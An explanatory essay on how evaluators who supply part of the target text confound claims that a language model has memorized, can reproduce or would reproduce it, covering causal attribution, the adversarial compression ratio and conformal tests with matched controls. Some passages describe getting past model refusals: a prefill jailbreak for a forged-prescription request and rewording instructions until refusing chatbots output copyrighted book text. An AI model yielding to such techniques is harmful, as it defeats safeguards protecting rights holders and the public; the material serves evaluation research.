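# Who caused the output when evaluators supply part of the target behaviour

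## Three claims a prompted output may be used to support

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built around one. People who test these models often put part of the answer they are looking for into the question. For example, a tester types the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book up to the words "perfectly normal", and the model adds "thank you very much", as in the book. A Stanford AI Lab article on copying by language models uses this example and reports that most models with around seven billion parameters (small by current standards) have memorized the line word for word.

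Copyright lawyers, safety researchers and model developers draw different conclusions from outputs like this one. Some conclude that the model has stored the text, others that it can produce the text, and others that it would produce the text in ordinary use, for someone who was not trying to get it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a fair amount of the disagreement over such tests comes from people citing evidence for one claim in support of another.

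### How a language model continues a text

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for computing with them. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, which is the text a user or tester enters, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the model on an enormous collection of documents and adjusting the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

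*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) explains these mechanics to lawyers using the prompt "once upon a". Suppose the model gives "time" a probability of 95 percent and spreads the other 5 percent over the rest of the vocabulary, with a little for "midnight" because Poe's "The Raven" was in the training data. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it outputs "time" on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in twenty produces a different token. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At a high enough temperature the output is close to random, although the weights have not changed.

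The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that precedes it:

P(continuation | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each token has a 90 percent probability. A given sequence of fifty tokens then appears about 0.5 percent of the time, and one of a hundred tokens about 0.0027 percent. For a long passage to appear word for word with any regularity, the model has to give the correct next token a probability close to 100 percent at almost every step. With distinctive prose, that seldom happens unless the model learned the passage itself.

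Immediately after this training, a model only continues text. Developers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. Safety training is a similar process that aims to make the model refuse certain requests. Companies may also add filters that screen prompts and outputs. The product the public uses therefore differs from the bare model, and a result obtained on one may not hold for the other.

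### Where testers supply content

Supplied content is anything the tester puts into the prompt that is part of the target output or points to it. It appears in three kinds of test.

Extraction tests check a model's output for text from its training data. A tester might prompt the model with the first fifty words of a newspaper article (the prefix) and see whether the output matches the next fifty (the suffix).

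Capability tests check whether a model can do a task, often a dangerous one. For example, a model might fail to break into a practice server, then succeed on its next attempt after the tester names the file that contains the flaw. Testers may also provide a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts.

A jailbreak is any prompt built to get round safety training. In a jailbreak test, the target behaviour is an answer that this training should have blocked. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to forge a doctor's prescription. The tester then writes the opening of the model's reply, "Certainly. Start with the letterhead", and the model continues from there. This kind of opening is called a prefill.

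### Stored, can and would

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) say in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model has memorized a text when it gives that text unusually high probability, a sign that the weights encode information about it. Extraction is narrower and means getting the model to reproduce memorized text in its output. To show from an output that the model has stored a text, the tester has to measure how probable the text is under the chosen prompts, then show that this probability is too high for general predictability to explain. Only then can the tester conclude that the text was in the training data and that the model memorized it.

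By that standard, the four words "thank you very much" are weak evidence, since a fluent model might add this stock phrase anyway. Stanford AI Lab found a less obvious case. Pythia 6.9B, an openly published research model, completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as in its training data, where the sequence occurs only once. An earlier version of the model, saved before training reached that sequence, completed it the same way, so the exact match does not show that the model memorized the list from a single exposure.

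The novel can supply much better evidence of storage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, the six-token prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their software took the output fifty tokens at a time and fed it back in as the next prompt. After 3,000 tokens, the original six had dropped out of the prompt. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers' code also inserted the next heading ("CHAPTER THREE" and so on). Since the original prompt and the headings contain almost none of the novel's text, the rest came from the weights, and the claim that this model stores this book is about as secure as such claims get.

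This result does not carry over to other books. With prefixes of fifty tokens, the same researchers could extract less than 2 percent of most of the 200 books they tried on this model. A failed extraction also does not show that a text is absent, because a model may encode a passage that no tested prompt brings out. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to a jukebox that contains the chosen record but plays it only half the time and otherwise swallows the coin.

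A claim about capability is a claim about what a model *can* do under stated conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also separates competence, having the ability, from performance, showing it on a particular occasion. Testers observe only performance. Jo and Wilson (2025) accordingly argue in *Position* that a test score is an inference about capability and depends on assumptions about what being capable of the task means, though many evaluators present it as a direct measurement.

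The amount of supplied content is one of the conditions. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that lengthening the prefix from 32 tokens to 64 and then 128 made the memorized continuation more likely in all three models tested. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. Saying that the model can reproduce *Beloved* therefore means little without stating how much of the book the tester typed in. Similarly, the successful run on the practice server shows that the model can exploit a flaw once someone has pointed to the right file, but not whether it could have found the file itself.

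The claim about what a model *would* do concerns propensity, which is how readily it does something under ordinary conditions without anyone steering it there. A model may rarely do something it is able to do, or tend to attempt something it can't. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates risk aversion with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50 percent and $500 with a probability of 1 percent. The $30 option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model that can do this sum may still take the certain $10, and it would be wrong to score that answer as bad arithmetic. Propensity measurement is newer than capability testing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds scoring scales for further traits to the four that earlier work covered. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for AI developers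 has them examine propensities as well as capabilities when they look for sources of serious risk.

Commercial chatbots can store text from the same book yet differ in their propensity to reproduce it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening words of the same Harry Potter novel and an instruction to continue it verbatim. In these tests, from August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. The researchers then varied the spelling and formatting of the instruction until Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 also produced text from the book. This shows that all four had stored at least part of it.

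Even a plain request like this differs somewhat from ordinary use, because the tester has supplied the opening and asked for the rest. The relevant figure would be the unassisted rate, which is how often the passage appears when nobody supplies any of it. The 304-page copy has almost no bearing on that rate. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues themselves think people are unlikely to copy books this way, because there are easier ways to pirate them. Cooper and Grimmelmann treat the frequency in normal use as an open empirical question and point out that the companies hold most of the records needed to answer it.

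In the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, the two sides addressed different claims of the two. The newspaper presented near-exact copies of its articles, which it had obtained by prompting ChatGPT with passages from a sentence to several paragraphs long. OpenAI replied that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". Both sides could be right, because the copies are evidence of what the model had stored, while OpenAI's reply concerns what ordinary users see.

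### Why the prompt and the model can both be causes

None of the three claims settles who is to blame for an output. Lawyers approach blame in two stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* treats separately: the conditions that in fact produced a harm, and the grounds on which the law limits responsibility for it. A tester may have caused an output without doing anything wrong, and a developer may be responsible for an output that a user worked hard to get.

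Under the but-for test, a simple test for causes in fact, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explains the test to juries in employment discrimination cases in *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." In the court's example, two cars collide after one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. The crash would not have happened if either driver had not made their mistake, so each mistake is a but-for cause. A but-for cause need not be the only cause or even the main one.

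The same applies to the novel. Llama 3.1 70B would not have written out Harry Potter on that run without the six tokens. If it had been given those tokens but had not been trained on the book's text, it would presumably have told some other story about a Mr. and Mrs. D. The prompt and the model both caused the output, so showing that one did does not rule out the other.

The but-for test requires care in naming the factor. Stanford AI Lab changed the family in the opening sentence to "Mr and Mrs Slytherin" and moved them to number twenty-one, and the continuation was still "perfectly normal, thank you very much". So the output depended on an opening of roughly that shape, not on Rowling's exact wording. "The model" is just as loose a description of a factor. Cooper and Grimmelmann asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and then a parody they had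 written themselves about spice and a diner. It repeated both equally well, although it had almost certainly never seen the parody. The model's general ability to follow instructions was therefore a but-for cause of the *Star Trek* output, but its training on *Star Trek* was not.

The economist Tyler Cowen used a case of this sort to mock the *Times*'s lawsuit. In his example, you measure a toothpick precisely enough, convert the length into binary and then into English, and find the day's lead article in it. This works only because the measuring instructions already contain the article, and any other toothpick would also yield it if you changed the instructions to suit. ChatGPT's copies were different because they continued into parts of the articles that the *Times* had not typed in.

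The but-for test gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it identifies the same two causes whether the tester supplied six tokens or half the book. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring how much of the output's information came from each cause.

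## Dividing an output between the prompt and the model

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have tried to improve on the but-for test, mostly because it fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Their revised tests help with some kinds of prompt, but they do not show how much the prompt and the model each contributed. Information theory measures each share in bits, but the shares depend on which cause is counted first.

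### Causes that need each other

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) uses the example of a forest fire with two possible sources, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If the wood is wet, the fire needs both, so both are but-for causes. If the wood is dry, either one would burn the forest down without the other, so neither is a but-for cause.

When a short prefix draws a long passage out of a model, the output depends on both the prompt and the model's training. The case is different when a tester pastes in an entire famous passage and asks the model to repeat it, because a model that had never seen the passage could copy it from the prompt. If the model has also memorized the passage well enough to produce it from the first line, then removing either the training on the passage or the rest of the pasted text would leave the output unchanged, so neither counts as a cause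 under the but-for test.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* deals with this by asking whether the outcome would depend on a factor under some contingency, that is, if certain other facts were changed. The analyst first writes the situation as variables and equations. If 1 means "happened" and 0 means "did not happen", the wet forest is fire = min(lightning, match) and the dry forest is fire = max(lightning, match). In the dry forest, the lightning is an actual cause because the fire would have depended on it if nobody had dropped the match. The definition also requires that the cause and the outcome both occurred, and that the cause includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match while sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because the sneeze is unnecessary.

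A further condition limits which contingencies count. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but most people would say only Suzy broke it. Halpern gets this result by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. With variables only for who threw, Billy's throw also counts as a cause. The pasted passage raises the same difficulty. If the model copied the words from the prompt, its memorized version was like Billy's rock, available but not used. The output is the same either way, so a tester would need evidence about the model's internal computation to tell copying from recall.

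Philosophers still dispute the right definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's original account, along with several revisions by Halpern and Pearl, and compares twelve formal definitions. The dispute matters little for an output that needed both the prefix and the training, because each is a but-for cause and any single but-for cause meets Halpern and Pearl's conditions.

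Lawyers have a similar test called NESS, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea in 1959, and Richard Wright later developed it. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) says a condition contributed to a result if it was a necessary part of some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result. When two fires merge and burn down a house, each belongs to a set (that fire, dry fuel, oxygen and so on) that would have been enough without the other fire, so both contributed. If only one sufficient set exists, as is usually the case in an extraction test with a short prefix, the NESS test gives the same answer as the but-for test.

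The NESS test is more useful for long prompts. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, twenty-six mill owners had each discharged sewage into a creek. No single discharge would have done harm, but together they made a neighbour's land useless, and the court held that all the owners had caused the injury. The sentences of a long prefix can work the same way. When researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 800-token passages of *Beloved*, perhaps no single sentence was necessary or sufficient for the output, but that would not mean that none of them helped.

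Halpern objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it together look sufficient for death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright answers that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was already dead by then. Halpern replies that one could then go on adding conditions, such as her not being immune and nobody giving her an antidote, with no obvious place to stop.

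Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which alternatives are considered. Halpern takes another of Wright's cases, in which two factories discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only have released 15 units or none, the second factory's 13 made no difference. If the first could have released 4, the second factory's discharge counts as a cause, because the injury would have depended on it had the first released 4. A tester similarly has to choose whether to compare an 800-token prefix with a 50-token prefix or with no prefix at all.

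So far every answer has been yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number, the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the factor. A candidate who wins 6–5 loses if any one supporter switches, so N is 0 and each supporter has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one supporter's vote matters, so N is 5 and each supporter has degree 1/6. Something that is not a cause has degree 0.

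In the dry forest, the lightning and the match each have degree 1/2. In the wet forest, each has degree 1, and so do the prefix and the training whenever the output needed both. The degrees do not add up to 1, and they would be the same if the tester had typed in half the book. They measure redundancy. If a prompt contained sixteen sentences and any one of them would have been enough, each sentence would have degree 1/16, while the training on the book would still have degree 1.

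Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and considers giving the variables weights. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both back the winner. If the first voter can split the 1,000 votes, the second still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which many people would find too high. Weights could correct this, but someone has to choose them, and for a prompt and a model, the weights are what the tester was trying to find out.

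Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, defining a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected to have, given what they knew before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which one, that marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Similarly, a user who types a stock phrase and unexpectedly gets a paragraph from a novel has full responsibility in this sense but very little blame. A tester who pastes in the start of the paragraph to obtain the rest has more blame because they know more about what the model is likely to produce. Chockler and Halpern leave intentions out of their definitions, so neither degree is enough to determine whether anyone acted wrongly.

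### Counting the contributions in bits

To compare the sizes of two contributions, one can measure how much each raised the probability of the output. A convenient scale is surprise:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the output)

An output with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A hint that picks out one file among 64 equally likely ones supplies six bits. Token probabilities multiply, so their surprises add, and fifty tokens at 90 percent each have a total surprise of about 7.6 bits.

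Suppose two models differ only in whether an invented passage of fifty tokens was in their training data. A tester measures the passage's surprisal under each model, with and without the prefix in the prompt.

| | No prefix | Prefix supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the passage | 100 bits | 60 bits |
| Trained on the passage | 30 bits | 1 bit |

The passage appears in about half of attempts with both the prefix and the training, but only about once in a billion attempts with the training alone. Compared with having neither, the prefix and the training together reduce the passage's surprisal by 99 bits, and the question is how to divide that reduction between them.

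With neither the prefix nor the training, the surprise is 100 bits. Adding the prefix first lowers it to 60, and adding the training then lowers it to 1, so the prefix accounts for 40 bits and the training for 59. In the other order, the training lowers the surprise from 100 bits to 30 and the prefix lowers it from 30 to 1, so the training accounts for 70 bits and the prefix for 29. Each cause accounts for 11 more bits when it is added first than when it is added second, because the two partly duplicate each other. For example, the prefix might reveal the characters' names, which training on the book would already make more likely.

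The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint venture in 1953. It averages what each participant adds over every possible order of joining:

- Prefix: (40 + 29) / 2 = 34.5 bits
- Training: (59 + 70) / 2 = 64.5 bits

The two shares add up to 99, and the average splits the 11 duplicated bits equally. The prompt's 35 percent and the model's 65 percent are average reductions in surprise for one passage and one prefix, compared with one particular model that had not seen the passage. They measure responsibility for the output only in this narrow sense. They are not the proportion of words that came from each source, and a court could not use them to determine anyone's share of the fault.

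The Shapley shares of 64.5 and 34.5 bits are averages, which are also the wrong figures for many purposes. Someone who wants to know how much training on the passage added, given this prompt, needs the 59 bits, and someone who wants to know how much the prefix helped the trained model needs the 29.

The shares also depend on the scale. If the tester averages probabilities instead of bits, the same four measurements give an even split. The passage has a probability of almost zero in three of the conditions and one half in the fourth, so the prefix and the training each get one quarter.

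The split also depends on how an analyst divides up the causes. Suppose neither cause reduces the surprise by itself, so it stays at 100 bits unless both are present, when it falls to 1 bit. Shapley averaging gives each cause 49.5 bits. The six tokens that started Llama 3.1 70B on its copy of the Harry Potter novel may nearly fit this pattern, which would give them half the credit for a 304-page book. If the prefix has two sentences, both necessary, an analyst could count them as separate causes. Each of the three causes then gets 33 bits, and the prefix's total rises from 49.5 to 66 bits even though the prompt is the same.

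Finally, the result depends on the model used for comparison. In the example, both models have learned English and differ only in one passage. Suppose the tester had instead used an untrained model that picks at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Each token would take 16 bits and the passage 800. Nearly all of the extra 700 bits would count as "training", but most of them would reflect learning English.

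If the only change is training on the passage, a fall from 60 bits to 1 is strong evidence that the model stored something from it, whatever share one assigns to the prefix. This comparison requires an otherwise identical model that never saw the text, which few testers have.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a measure that needs only one model. They compare the length of the text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it:

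adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the target / tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it

The reasoning is that if a short prompt yields a much longer text, the rest must have come from the weights. In the simplest version of the test, a text counts as memorized if the ratio of its length to the prompt's length, in tokens, is above 1. A program searches for the prompt by repeatedly changing its tokens to make the target more probable, and it tries different lengths. The prompts it finds are often gibberish. In the paper's opening example, a four-token prompt produces the twelve-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question", a ratio of 3.

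Schwarzschild and colleagues also considered stricter cutoffs. One was the compression ratio that an ordinary program such as GZIP, which has not memorized the text, achieves on it. Another was the ratio achieved by a language model known never to have trained on the text. They left the choice open and presented the ratio as a framework for settling disputes over fair use of data.

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported a test of the method in an appendix to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with a line widely attributed to the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The search found a 14-token prompt for this 17-token target, a ratio of 17/14, or 1.21. They then tried a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals. Llama 2 13B could not have memorized it, because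 the model's training had ended long before. The search still found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token sentence, a ratio of 1.05. Because the method counts any ratio above 1 as memorization, it wrongly classified the sentence as memorized.

The successful prompt for Brunson's sentence contains several words from that sentence, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario". This is prompt leakage, meaning that the search put part of the target output in the prompt. The *Hamlet* prompt has the same fault to a lesser degree, since it includes "to be" run together as one word. The Gretzky prompt shares no words with its target.

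The check has limits, however, and Cooper and colleagues had to change the condition for success. The original definition requires the model to output the target under greedy decoding. The released code instead feeds the model the correct text and checks that the correct next token is its first choice at every position. The two tests should agree. But the search stops at the first match, often with a very thin margin between the correct token and the runner-up, so tiny numerical differences can change a token. In 11 of 16 runs, the code reported success for a prompt that did not reproduce the target. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that this error affected the published results.

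They therefore accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities was at least 90 percent, using a geometric mean because the probabilities multiply. At exactly that level, the Gretzky line would appear in about 17 percent of samples and Brunson's sentence in about 9 percent. The ratio of 1.05 thus comes from a modified version of the test, and it clears the cutoff by a single token, since one more token in the prompt would have made it exactly 1.

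Even so, one false positive is enough to show that passing this version of the test does not by itself establish memorization, though the model may still have memorized Gretzky's line. A cutoff of 1.1 would separate the two sentences, but choosing it after seeing both results would prove nothing. A sound cutoff would have to come from running the search on many texts the model never saw.

Counting in bits suggests why the method is vulnerable. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a token that the search can choose freely may carry up to about 15 bits. Twenty-two of them can carry about 330 bits, while a good language model could typically encode a fluent English sentence of 23 tokens in less than half of that. The ratio counts a rare symbol in the prompt and a predictable "the" in the target as one token each. A prompt can therefore have fewer tokens than its target and still have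 room for all the information in the target.

### Penalties for giving away the answer

Cooper and colleagues suggest charging the prompt for words it shares with the target:

adjusted ratio = target length / (prompt length + λ × overlap)

The overlap is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses, and λ is the penalty for each. With λ at 0, the formula gives the original ratio. With λ at 1, a single reused token would lower the ratio for Brunson's sentence to 23/23, which no longer passes, and eight would lower it to 23/30, or 0.77. The Gretzky ratio stays at 1.21. Cooper and colleagues offer the formula as an observation and have not validated it or proposed a value for λ.

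Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, had already built a penalty of this kind into the search itself. They used one language model to write questions that would lead another to reproduce a passage. The writing model rephrased each question 24 times per round for three rounds, and the program kept the version with the highest score:

score = α × (overlap of output with suffix) − (1 − α) × (overlap of prompt with suffix)

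Without the second term, the best prompt would contain the suffix and an instruction to repeat it. The setting α determines how heavily copying counts against a prompt. Kassem and colleagues measured overlap with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

The penalty worked as intended. On GitHub code, the model Tulu's output had an average overlap with the suffix of 0.359 when it was given the researchers' questions, compared with 0.274 when it was given the original prefixes. The questions themselves overlapped less with the suffix than the prefixes did (0.104 against 0.124), so the higher score did not come from putting more of the suffix's wording into the prompt.

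A question can still reveal the content of a passage without using its words. In the main experiments, another model wrote the first version of each question after seeing the whole passage, including the suffix the question was meant to elicit. One example question asks for the exact scene in which Harry Potter receives his first letter from Hogwarts, and how he reacts. A model could write much of that scene from general knowledge of the story. Kassem and colleagues got similar scores when they wrote the questions from the prefix alone, so knowledge of the suffix does not seem to explain most of their results.

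They also ran the method on books outside the training data. It scored 23.3 out of 100 on books the model had trained on and 16.7 on books it had not. The 6.6-point gap is some evidence of memorization, provided the two groups of books were otherwise equally easy to predict. But even with the penalty in place, the score on text the model could not have memorized was 72 percent of the score on text it had trained on. An overlap penalty can make a search less likely to copy the answer into the prompt, but it cannot measure how much of the remaining score the model would have achieved without having seen the text.

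## Running the same prompts on text the model never saw

A tester with only one model can make an easier comparison between two sets of text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues introduce it with a deliberately bad memorization test. They pasted the first fifty tokens of a Wikipedia article into a prompt and told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chatbot whose training data is public, to repeat them word for word. They did this with 3,000 articles from the training data, and the model repeated 70.1 percent of the passages exactly.

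The model repeated 70 percent of the sampled training articles, which on its own could have looked like memorization. Given the same instruction with 3,000 Wikipedia articles that date from after its training, it repeated 70.6 percent, a difference well within sampling error. The model could copy the words from the prompt in both cases, so its success on the training articles is no evidence that it had memorized any of them.

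Cooper and colleagues call this a matched comparison. The later articles, which are the matched controls, resemble the articles under test and go through the same procedure, but the model cannot have memorized them.

### Definitions that a "repeat after me" prompt satisfies

Two widely cited definitions of extraction would count those repeated articles as successes. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) called a string extractable if some prefix makes it the model's most likely continuation. They admitted in a footnote that the prompt "Repeat the following sentence" makes any string qualify. They added that banning that wording would not help, because a tester could ask the model to put the sentence in lower case instead. They avoided the problem by using only short prefixes.

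Short prefixes did not remove every false positive. GPT-2, the model Carlini and colleagues tested, also gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to repetitions of "I love you", which a model can continue without having memorized any particular document. They therefore looked for text that was unusually probable under GPT-2 compared with a reference, such as a smaller model or a file-compression program. More than 600 of the 1,800 outputs they selected were word-for-word training text.

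*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) allowed any prompt that an adversary could construct without access to the training data. This does not exclude "repeat after me" either, since people can have a text without having the training data, as a newspaper has its own articles.

In practice, Nasr and colleagues used a much stricter test than their definition required. They prompted open models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia and counted an output only if at least fifty consecutive tokens matched the training data. They chose fifty after checking for overlaps between the largest training set and news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

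The standard prefix-and-suffix test, as defined in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), requires the prompt to be the text that comes just before the target in a training document. Such a prompt seldom contains the target, but it may still make the target easy to guess. A test on training text alone cannot show how often the model would guess correctly.

### The test step by step

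Cooper and colleagues use matched controls to measure how often that happens. Their method is a conformal test, which ranks one result among a set of comparable results:

1. The tester chooses the candidates, which are passages that were in the training data or that the tester suspects were in it.
2. The tester collects N controls, selecting them in the same way as the candidates but from text the model did not train on.
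3. Before looking at any scores, the tester fixes the procedure (the model, the prompts, the way software picks tokens and the method of scoring) and an acceptable false-positive rate.
4. The tester scores the candidates and the controls with that procedure. A typical score is the probability of the suffix given the prefix.
5. For each candidate, the tester computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

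6. If p is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate, the tester claims that the model memorized the candidate. Otherwise the tester makes no claim.

Suppose two of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. The candidate passes if the tester chose a false-positive rate of 5 percent, but not 1 percent, which would require it to score higher than all 99 controls.

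If the model had not trained on the candidate either, the candidate would be like any of the controls. It would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 3 percent chance of finishing in the top three. The 1 in the formula counts the candidate itself. A p-value of 0.03 means that an unseen passage would rank this high at most 3 percent of the time, not that there is a 3 percent chance that the model failed to memorize the passage.

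The same rule can be stated as a threshold that a candidate's score must exceed. With 99 controls and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. With N controls, the strictest possible threshold is the highest control score, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1/(N + 1). For 99 controls that is 1 percent, so a tester who wants a rate of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 controls.

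In the "repeat after me" test, each passage scores 1 if the model repeats it and 0 if not. About 70 percent of the controls score 1, so at any useful false-positive rate the threshold is also 1. No candidate can exceed that, so the tester makes no claim, even without a rule against that kind of prompt. Anything that makes training text and unseen text equally easy to produce also raises the threshold. Jalen Brunson's sentence served as a single control of this kind for the adversarial compression ratio.

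The false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who tries 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1 percent should expect about five false claims. The simplest way to limit the chance of making any false claim is to divide the acceptable chance by the number of candidates to get the rate for each. Keeping that chance below 5 percent for 5,000 candidates would take about 100,000 controls.

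The rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1 percent, Cooper and colleagues calculate that 95 percent of sets will have a true rate between about 0.03 and 0.2 percent.

### Why the controls have to match

The calculation assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that if the model had never seen the candidate, swapping its score with any control's would not change the probabilities. The assumption fails if the candidates are weather reports and the controls are poems, because weather reports are easier to predict and would tend to score higher even if the model had trained on neither.

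Dates cause a less obvious mismatch. The easiest way to find unseen text is to take text published after the model's training data was collected, but vocabulary, topics and style change over time, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) points out. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) studied membership inference, the attempt to work out whether a text was in a model's training data. It compared Wikipedia text held back from training with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The model had trained on neither, but the membership tests still told them apart because they were detecting when the text was written. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) likewise found that a threshold based on later text can end up testing for date.

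*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) warns that sets which are hard to tell apart on average can still differ in their outliers. Matching the two sets on average may therefore not be enough here, because at a low false-positive rate a handful of the highest-scoring controls determine the threshold.

One remedy is to use text from just before and just after the training cutoff, but the cutoff may be unclear. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its training data may include material from after the official date.

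These two problems lead to opposite errors. If the controls are harder to predict than unseen candidates would be, the threshold is too low and the tester makes more false claims than the stated rate allows. If some controls were in the training data after all, the threshold may be too high and the tester misses passages the model memorized. Researchers generally prefer the second error because they consider a false claim of memorization worse than a missed case.

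### Wikipedia with short and long suffixes

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which only continues text. They compared 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, all in the training data, with 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. The time gap is fairly small, though text from the same years that the developers left out of training would have been a closer match.

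Each prompt was a fifty-token prefix. With greedy decoding, the model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 percent of the candidates. The controls gave a false-positive floor of 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate (1.84 / 7.54, or 24 percent) is what one would expect for text the model had never seen. One cannot tell from these rates which of the 377 successful completions were lucky guesses.

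When the model had to complete fifty tokens, the rate for candidates fell to 0.74 percent and the floor to 0.04 percent. The model completed one control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, and the floor would have been lower without it.

Very short completions are much weaker evidence of memorization. When the completion was a single token, the model was right for 65 percent of the candidates and 58 percent of the controls. A study that counts short matches in training text without controls cannot distinguish memorization from good guessing. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study of books on these grounds. That study used plot summaries as prompts, which may have supplied some of the matching words.

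Greedy decoding also misses memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which greedy decoding from the model Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so the output went wrong there and never recovered. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step gave the whole suffix a 16.2 percent chance of appearing.

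Testers can calculate such a probability without generating thousands of outputs, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. Cooper and colleagues scored the Wikipedia passages this way, again allowing only the forty most likely tokens at each step, and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1 percent:

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
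| Candidates above the threshold | 1.16% | 2.74% |
| After subtracting the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model can easily predict many ten-token suffixes it never saw, so a candidate of that length must be nearly certain to stand out from unseen text. Unseen fifty-token suffixes almost never appear word for word in the model's output, so a candidate of that length stands out even at a probability of one in 100,000. The longer suffix therefore gives a lower rate of exact copying but reveals more memorization.

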